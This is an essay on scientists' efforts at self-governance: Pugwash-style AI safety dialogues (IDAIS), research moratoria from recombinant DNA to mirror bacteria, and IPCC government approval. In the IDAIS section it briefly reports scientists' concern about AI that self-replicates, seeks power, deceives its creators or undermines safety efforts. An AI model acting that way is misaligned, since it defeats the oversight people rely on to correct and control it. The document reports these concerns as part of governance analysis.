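In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics and eventually eliminate them. The citation does not mention any treaty or credit the conferences with producing one. Later writers, including two who wanted to hold similar conferences on AI, have sometimes read more into the prize.

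### Calls for a Pugwash for AI

In 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé, in *AI's Pugwash Moment*, called for a new Pugwash movement and described the old one as "powerful enough" to win the Nobel. Slaughter is a former head of policy planning at the State Department, and Chehadé used to run ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. They wanted scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. Governments and international organisations had already written many sets of principles, so the movement would mostly connect the people working on them and put the agreed measures into practice.

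For regulation they proposed a loose network of self-governing groups, like those that keep the internet running. As an example of its resilience, they cited ICANN, the technical body that declined Ukraine's request, after the 2022 invasion, to remove Russia's .ru domain from the internet's master directory. They conceded that a hub that only gathers information can't act on it quickly, and that AI also needs an institution with the power to make and carry out decisions, such as a functioning UN Security Council. In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) repeated the appeal for scientists to take the lead.

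The proposal draws more on Pugwash's reputation than on its method. Pugwash brought together a small group from two hostile camps and kept the press out. A gathering of every relevant profession from every continent would be more representative, but its members would find it much harder to speak frankly or work through a calculation together.

Pugwash itself has since taken up AI, through both a small consultation and a larger assembly. On 13 July 2026, it brought 20 specialists to Rome for a day's consultation on AI and nuclear weapons. Over the next three days, it helped to organise a much larger assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists public awareness as one of the event's two purposes, whereas a confidential channel is meant to keep discussions private.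 A smaller laureates' assembly in Chicago the year before did keep its panel discussions off the record, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025).

*Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people came to Castel Gandolfo for the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, including nuclear specialists, religious leaders, and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Clarke mentions no serving officials. The assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for a treaty against the reckless integration of AI into the command and launch of nuclear weapons, and says that no automated system should make the final decision to launch. It also calls on governments to forbid fully automated self-improvement of AI unless someone can monitor it and, if necessary, halt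 it. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the text "a useful starting point" whose value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

AI's closest equivalent to the early Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The meetings are organised by the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit according to its *Our mission*. The forum began inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Each meeting lasts a few days and ends with a statement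 that participants sign by name. The discussions are private, but the conclusions are much more public than those of a typical track-two meeting.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
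| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies; safety guarantees from developers; money for safety research and for ways to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory evaluation and monitoring of advanced models; red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate; research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors; tests before release, and delays where necessary, under a legal compact; compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA |

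The Venice proposals went furthest on institutions. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains how an international body might eventually enforce the safety guarantees, for example by making market access depend on compliance. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, while the Shanghai statement held that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, isn't a neutral observer, since its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

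In London the emphasis moved from AI that escapes control to people who misuse it. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, by April 2027. They wanted the leading countries, naming the United States and China, to build their own capacity to evaluate models. Misuse was probably a shrewd choice of subject, because a criminal group that can shut down a power grid threatens both countries, and neither has to accept limits on its own military to counter that threat.

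Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original beside the official Chinese translation, and the two don't quite match. The English defines non-state actors as non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. A private hacking group that works for a state could therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The closing appeal puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These differences are probably translation errors and do no harm in a declaration, though the definition would matter a great deal in a treaty.

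### Access, companies and something to negotiate

IDAIS has good access to the Chinese government. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the first four statements. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and signatory, met the city's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice minister of science. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries of those conversations don't reveal which risks they discussed.

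IDAIS's accounts of its first four meetings describe no similar session with serving American officials. In the early 1960s, Pugwash's participants included a future White House science adviser and Soviet delegates approved by the Party, so ideas could reach the leaders of both countries. IDAIS may have a strong connection only on the Chinese side. Other unofficial visitors have tried to fill the gap. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report on their trip to China about two weeks before the American and Chinese presidents met there in May 2026. They went as researchers without a government mandate, but described themselves as making "the American case" on the danger of losing control of AI.

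AI dialogues differ most clearly from Pugwash in their need for company ties. States built the nuclear weapons, so scientists could influence the builders by persuading governments. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a dialogue meant to influence them needs to include their people. Of the 32 signatories at Shanghai, at least four held company posts: a researcher at Anthropic, an adviser to xAI and Scale AI, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and the head of the Chinese firm RealAI. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance had signed in Beijing. Chinese companies have thus sent founders and executives, but the Anthropic researcher is the only employee of a leading American developer to have signed any of the first four statements.

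Participants from AI companies know what the newest systems can do, which most professors don't, but they also have a commercial interest in where limits are set. Pugwash had a milder version of this problem, because many of its physicists advised weapons programmes. But the statements don't read as though companies had written them. The London signatories wanted thresholds for testing and delay in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

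Pugwash's best-documented success also contributed to a negotiation that was already under way. When scientists proposed the black boxes, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about seismic monitoring and needed a way to resolve the dispute. Scientists who work on AI have had fewer negotiations to contribute to. An earlier official dialogue between China and the United States had not met since May 2024, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted, and the new one that the two governments launched in May 2026 is a forum for discussion without a draft treaty. In an interview that the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) published in March, Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum observed that enthusiasm for the international AI safety summits had faded. He suggested that research institutes and national laboratories in different countries work towards a shared understanding of the risks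 in the meantime.

IDAIS's organisers have kept up contacts between meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that a Safe AI Forum delegation visited the university in March 2026 for talks with Yao and others. Some of the same scientists are also appealing to the public. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that on 13 October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and around 400 others from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures.

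Creating that body would require negotiation, but the United States and China could carry out much of the London statement without it. Each could test models for dangerous capabilities and make DNA screening compulsory at home. They would need an agreement to exchange warnings about attacks, and scientists from both countries could help by working out in advance what a warning should contain and how to share it without revealing the method of attack.

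## Scientists who restrict their own research

Scientists can choose not to do an experiment without a government's agreement. In 1939, Szilard pushed for secrecy about fission. Time's *Doomsday* found no similar attempt at self-policing until 1974, when molecular biologists postponed certain gene-splicing experiments.

A call to halt research is most persuasive when it comes from the people who would otherwise do that research, because they know which experiments are dangerous and they lose something by stopping. Whether others comply depends largely on what they expect their rivals to do. Scientific credit goes to whoever publishes first, so a biologist who stops alone may lose years of work, but she loses little if everyone stops. It is hard for scientists to stay confident for long that their rivals will hold back. A halt usually becomes a rule when a funder refuses money to anyone who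 breaks it.

### The moratorium of 1974

Yi (2025) traces the episode to Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In December 1970 his graduate student Janet Mertz began work on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. She planned to put recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) containing the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a course in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn.

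By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing much easier, since any two pieces of DNA that it cut would stick together. Biologists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. The result was a letter to scientific journals in July 1974 from eleven scientists, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

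- giving bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or resistance or toxin genes that their strain didn't already carry;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

The letter's signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

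A biologist could easily tell whether the request covered her own work, and the planned meeting meant she wouldn't have to wait indefinitely. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists but describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so that can only mean that no breach came to light. Some scientists went further than the letter asked. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

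### Four levels of containment

The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* is the fullest account, written by Fredrickson (1991), who became NIH's director in 1975. About 90 American scientists attended, along with some 60 from 12 other countries. Berg settled the invitation list, choosing people for their expertise or involvement in the research, and none represented an organisation. A few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. NIH paid most of the costs.

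The participants' central idea was that containment should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and listed experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
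| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally swap genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Cloning random fragments of DNA from mammals or birds | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Extending antibiotic resistance in the most virulent human pathogens | Airlocks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weak bacteria |
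| Deferred | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or toxin genes | None yet adequate |

The weak bacteria were the meeting's best technical idea. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, urged his colleagues to design strains that would die outside the laboratory. As a hypothetical example, if one culture in a thousand escaped and one escaped culture in a million survived, the combined risk would be one in a billion, provided the two failures were independent. Nobody had real figures, and Berg and colleagues conceded that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

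On the last evening, the lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson recalls that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and Berg called for a show of hands just before lunch. The statement passed, with four or five people voting against it. They included James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium but now wanted the moratorium lifted without such detailed restrictions, and Stanley Cohen, another signatory, who objected to approving wording he hadn't seen.

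### A condition of funding

NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The permanent guidelines took another sixteen months and three public drafts. According to the NIH (1976) announcement of 23 June, they were stricter than the Asilomar statement and applied to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Scientists could ignore the rules only if they gave up NIH money. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily.

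The change came just in time, because gene splicing was already attracting money, and a purely voluntary halt might not have withstood the competition that followed. Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the moratorium letter, co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to sell products made by gene splicing. Early in 1977, a group at his university in San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a carrier for the DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. The group destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

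NIH didn't substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. None of the feared accidents had happened by 1991, but Fredrickson argued that this shouldn't count against the people at Asilomar, because they couldn't have known how things would turn out.

### What Asilomar left out

On the third morning, conference staff handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists shouldn't regulate their field alone and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had more say. Participants never formally discussed the letter.

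Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha later built on that complaint in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015). They argued that Asilomar was a poor model because the scientists had reduced a broad public question to whether organisms might escape from laboratories. Only scientists could answer that narrower question, so defining the issue this way kept them in charge. Some of what Fredrickson reports fits this reading, such as the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg voicing his worry that the recommendations would become legislation.

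The fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference revived the argument over it. The title of the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* (2025) points to two large omissions from the conference, profit and weapons. Stanford had applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, three months before the conference. The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar while it was building up a secret biological weapons programme. A draft environmental statement from NIH (1976) soon took a wider view than the conference had, including "possible deliberate misuse" among the issues.

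Defenders reply that the narrowness was deliberate and sensible. Lewis (2009) argues that containment was the one question the biologists had to settle before research could resume, and that science could in principle answer it. They barely settled even that question in three and a half days. They also soon lost control. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents reviewed them.

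I think the conference's defenders are right that a narrow agenda was a reasonable way to decide whether to resume work that spring. But the critics are right to question the conference's reputation, because such an agenda is a bad model for deciding whether a technology should exist or who should own it. The organisers of the anniversary meeting at Asilomar seem to have accepted part of this criticism, because they put biological weapons and AI on the programme.

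### Bird flu and edited embryos

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American biosecurity board asked journals to withhold the details. In January 2012 the two men and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they later extended to about a year. The board reversed itself in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full by June.

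As far as anyone knows, the researchers kept to the pause, but it began after the experiments that caused the alarm. It gave governments time to write rules. NIH had paid for both projects, and the U.S. government issued a framework for funding such work in February 2013. Several revisions followed, most recently the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The prohibition came 14 years after the scientists' pause. Infection Control Today (2026) quotes experts who fear that the policy will harm public health.

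Self-restraint failed to prevent heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm and therefore of later generations. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee opposed such changes in 2015 (UN News, 2015). That December, the organisers of a summit convened by the American, British and Chinese academies called clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV.

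Hundreds of laboratories could have edited an embryo by then, and an ordinary fertility clinic could have transferred it to a womb. The academies had also set conditions instead of asking for a halt, and He Jiankui cited a 2017 report by the American academies to support his application for ethical approval. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some tried to dissuade him, but none spoke out publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

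*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, published in Nature in 2019 by a group that included Berg, called for a global moratorium on clinical uses. In September 2020 an international commission of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society proposed more permanent oversight. An International Scientific Advisory Panel would judge whether the technique was safe and reliable enough for a proposed use, a second body would consider new categories of use, and scientists would have a way to report a colleague. National regulators would still make the final decisions. The panel remains a proposal.

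### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise molecules by shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium at all. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

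Nobody can build mirror bacteria yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count, published a warning about them in Science, with a technical report of about 300 pages. According to a summary in National Academies slides, the scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria given current understanding, but that work on mirror molecules for medicines continue.

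Like Berg, some of them were giving up their own plans. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. Little money was at stake, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) found only two relevant American grants, both from 2019, worth nearly $4 million together.

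Institutions have responded quickly but differently. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist, reports that signatories at the 2025 Asilomar meeting opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund but took no position. The workshop proceedings, published in 2026, record individual speakers' doubts, including that natural barriers may limit progress towards a mirror organism and that it is too early to identify ways to reduce the risk.

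The strongest response is the American policy of July 2026, which counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers who violate it can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The policy came only 19 months after the scientists' warning. But the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to pursue legislation and treaties alongside faster measures, because laws and treaties take so long.

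Scientists still disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by the hosts of a September 2026 conference in Singapore, describes a synthetic cell that a Minnesota team assembled from non-living parts. The cell could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It isn't a mirror cell, but building a mirror cell would require similar skills. The hosts would increase scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a mirror bacterium.

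### When a halt holds

Four conditions seem to make self-restraint easier: few laboratories, shared funders, low commercial stakes and work that colleagues can see.

| Case | Able laboratories | Funders | Commercial stakes | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens | Mostly public | Low, then rising fast | High | Held until rules arrived |
| H5N1, 2012 | A handful | Mostly public | Low | High after the first results | Held, but started late |
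| Heritable editing, 2018 | Hundreds | Many | Moderate | Low | Failed |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | None yet | Few | Low for bacteria, higher for molecules | Fairly high | No known breach |

The more laboratories there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. If each has a 95% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 60% with ten laboratories and 0.6% with a hundred. This is most serious when a single breach is enough to cause harm, as with the birth of a gene-edited child or the escape of a mirror bacterium.

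Only a handful of companies train frontier AI, so the field does well on the first condition for now. But other developers tend to catch up as costs fall, and some release their models for anyone to copy, so a longer halt would have to cover more of them. The companies have no shared funder like NIH because their money comes from investors and sales. They do depend on a few chip suppliers, and a government could use that dependence as leverage, but scientists couldn't.

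Commercial stakes are the worst problem. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists should settle such questions early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field it is too late. If an AI researcher refuses to run an experiment, her employer will probably give it to someone else. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what is running in it. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium in secret would have gained little, because she needed to publish to get credit, whereas a company can profit from a result it never publishes.

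AI researchers have already tried a version of Berg's letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a call for all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed. No leading developer paused in response, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. Most of the signatories weren't training such systems and so had no such work of their own to pause, whereas Berg's group had experiments to defer. The 2023 request was also harder to follow than Berg's, even for a willing developer, because a company can't know exactly how capable a model is until it has trained it. A biologist knows before starting an experiment whether it involves cloning a toxin gene. The AI scientists' letter of October 2026 asks for an international body instead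 of a pause.

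## The IPCC, where scientists write and governments approve

The members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are 195 governments, not the scientists who write its reports. Under the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, the Panel takes all major decisions at its plenary sessions, where the governments are represented by delegates. People who ask for an "IPCC for AI" often picture a panel of scientists who tell governments what is true.

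The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Governments elect its chair and the rest of its Bureau, the scientists who manage the work between sessions. In 2002 they replaced the chair, Robert Watson, who wanted to stay. Governments also pay for the work, commission the reports, settle the outlines and approve the summaries. Scientists choose the authors and do the writing. The authors work unpaid, alongside their ordinary jobs.

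### One report, from outline to publication

The first volume of the fifth assessment, on the physical science of climate change, took a little over four years. In July 2009 experts met in Venice to draft an outline, a step the IPCC calls scoping. That October, governments met in Bali and agreed on the chapters. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) require a report to fit the work plan that governments approved, so authors can't simply add a chapter that governments left out.

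Governments can fight hard over an outline. They negotiated the outlines for the seventh assessment at Hangzhou, China, before any author had started writing the reports. The session closed more than 30 hours late, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained that some delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in the working documents.

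For the 2013 volume, governments and other organisations then nominated more than 1,000 experts. The scientists on the working group's bureau chose from the nominees, and governments couldn't make them pick a sympathetic one. The rules also let the bureau add people known for their publications. It had to balance scientific views, regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. Hicks and Ward's *IPCC report writing process* counts 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, plus more than 600 people who contributed smaller pieces.

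The authors wrote three drafts, and by the IPCC's count they received 54,677 comments on them.

| Draft | Who commented | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First | 659 experts | 21,400 |
| Second | 800 experts and 26 governments | 31,422 |
| Final | 32 governments | 1,855 |

Chapter authors answered the comments in writing, and the IPCC later published the comments and answers. A ministry's comment on a chapter had no more formal weight than a professor's.

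Governments took more control in Stockholm in September 2013, when their delegates spent four days approving the Summary for Policymakers, the only part of the report that most ministers read. In line-by-line approval, a co-chair puts a sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and lead authors explain whether the chapters support the new wording. Once nobody objects, the sentence is approved and delegates move to the next one. Difficult passages go to smaller groups, which often work into the night. At a similar session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates resisted any firm statement that people were changing the climate. After a long argument about the adjective, the meeting settled on a "discernible" human influence.

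Delegates don't vote on the text. Under the IPCC's principles, they are expected to make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a government can put its dissent on record. Co-chairs are reluctant to go ahead over an objection, though, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours.

Once the summary was finished, the governments accepted the 14 chapters as a whole. By the IPCC's definition, acceptance means that governments judge the material comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed it line by line. The full report must carry a notice that governments accepted it but did not approve it in detail.

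### What the authors can refuse

Authors have the most control over their own chapters. They can reject any review comment, including a government's, and the procedures make the lead authors responsible for the content. Governments could refuse to accept a report, but according to the procedures, its size and technical detail limit how much governments can change in a session.

Authors have less control over the summary. It has to be consistent with the chapters, and under the procedures coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, "should be consulted" to ensure this, but they have no veto. In practice, a co-chair is unlikely to accept a sentence after a lead author has told the meeting that the chapters contradict it, so authors can usually keep false statements out.

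The scientists have much less protection against deletions, because a summary can leave out a true sentence and still be consistent with the chapters. When a delegate wants to cut a sentence, the scientists have no rule to invoke, but they can argue, offer milder wording or threaten to walk out. An author can also withdraw from the summary, but the text goes ahead anyway. The economist Richard Tol withdrew from the summary of another volume of the fifth assessment because he found the draft too alarmist.

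Approval can also change the chapters. After the session, lead authors revise any passages that no longer match the summary, and they must list the changes in writing. The changes should be small, since the summary has to agree with the chapters.

Dessein's finding about vetoes suggests that some cuts may never appear in the record. An author who has sat through one approval session can guess which sentences governments would reject at the next, and may leave them out of her draft so that no government has to object.

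### The cuts of April 2014

The best-documented case of political editing is the summary of the fifth assessment's third volume, on mitigation (reducing emissions), which delegates approved in Berlin in April 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had co-led the chapter on international cooperation and was responsible for the matching section of the summary.

*Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) describes how a small group of delegates removed whatever made any government uncomfortable from that section. Sometimes one or two countries were enough to remove a sentence. The delegates cut about three-quarters of the text, and several of Stavins's fellow lead authors suggested renaming the document the Summary *by* Policymakers. *Understanding the IPCC* (Stavins, 2014), published a week later, explains that the governments found the deleted passages inconsistent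 with their own positions in the climate negotiations and hadn't questioned their scientific validity.

The approved text that remained was accurate but close to useless. It notes that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, offers lessons about participation, implementation, flexibility and environmental effectiveness, but doesn't say what they are.

Stavins told a reporter, in an article that 1619 Education carries, that refusing to go along would have "brought down the house of cards", because governments would then not have approved the summary at all. The working group's three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that he had raised "relevant and important questions".

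Delegates in Berlin also removed figures in which the authors had grouped countries' emissions by income, using the World Bank's four categories. Much of the recent growth in emissions had come from the upper-middle-income group, which included China. The 1992 climate convention divides countries differently, into industrialised countries with heavier duties and everyone else. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several developing countries saw the income groups as a first step towards giving them new duties.

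Participants argued about these cuts in the journal *Science* that July. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi treated the loss as serious and wanted researchers to find better ways of grouping countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also helped write the IPCC report, replied in effect that no grouping is politically neutral. For example, in 2010 China emitted more carbon dioxide than the United States in total but little more than a third as much per person, and far less if the count starts in 1850. All of these comparisons are correct, but they favour different sides in a negotiation.

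That is a good reason to show several groupings side by side, but not to leave them all out. The deleted figures remained in the report's technical summary, which governments don't approve line by line, so anyone who knew to look there could find them. John Booth Broome, an Oxford philosopher who worked on the report, recalled the same week in *At the IPCC*, an essay for the *London Review of Books*. He had watched delegates bargain over a few short paragraphs on ethics.

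### A weaker text or a binding one

Stavins's experience supports the view that approval weakens the text. Chris Field, who co-chaired the fifth assessment's volume on climate impacts, defended the approved wording to the same reporter as "one-hundred percent consistent with the science", though he admitted that some sentences had picked up so many qualifications that they resembled Christmas trees. The two accounts are compatible, since a summary can lose three-quarters of a section and remain consistent with the science.

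Defenders of approval say it makes findings harder for governments to deny. The Friends World Committee for Consultation (2025), a Quaker body that observes IPCC sessions, describes government adoption of the summaries as "a line of accountability". De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* (2022), based partly on watching plenaries between 2014 and 2022, explores how approval turns scientific facts into "diplomatic" ones. She found real disagreement about how to interpret the science, but when a sentence touched on the UN climate negotiations, the session became ordinary diplomacy.

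There is decent evidence that the IPCC's findings have influenced governments and courts after publication. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that the findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's commitment to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and that international courts have cited them. *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk as countries clash* (Civillini, 2024) recounts that the sixth assessment played a prominent part in the first "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. That review ended in 2023 with governments agreeing for the first time to begin moving away from fossil fuels. In 2021 every member government, including the big oil exporters, had approved a sentence calling human influence on warming "unequivocal".

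It is harder to show that line-by-line approval caused any of this. Governments that approve a summary can still resist it elsewhere. In October 2018 they all approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped the UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report. Some influential findings never went through line-by-line approval. The fourth assessment's mitigation volume, from 2007, estimated that rich countries would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020 to meet a strict climate target. This range was in a chapter but not in the approved summary. Negotiators still cited the page in a footnote to the 2007 Bali Action Plan, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the range when it upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25%. Governments have also acted on ozone assessments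 without approving the wording.

Approval probably helps most with basic physical findings, where a government that objects has to dispute the evidence in front of everyone else. It does the most damage when the subject is what governments have done or should do, because they are then editing an assessment of their own conduct. Even Stavins didn't conclude that the IPCC should be abandoned. He and Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs who had answered him, later contributed to a paper by Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016) that stressed the IPCC's importance as the most visible line of communication between researchers and policymakers.

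### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Since January 2024, governments have argued over when the IPCC should publish its seventh assessment. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, told Reuters that governments usually approve a timetable in "a matter of minutes". One group of countries wants all three volumes finished before the second global stocktake, which is due to end at a UN climate conference in late 2028. Another group wants more time.

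By October 2026 they had failed at five sessions in a row. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa, they narrowed seven proposals to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, lists the four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
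| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The scientists who co-chair the working groups had proposed the first option. European countries, small island states, the least developed countries and many Latin American ones wanted the reports in time for the stocktake. India and Saudi Arabia proposed the third option in their submissions, and Russia called it ideal. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) adds Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus to the countries that favoured 2029. China and Kenya have also pressed for more time.

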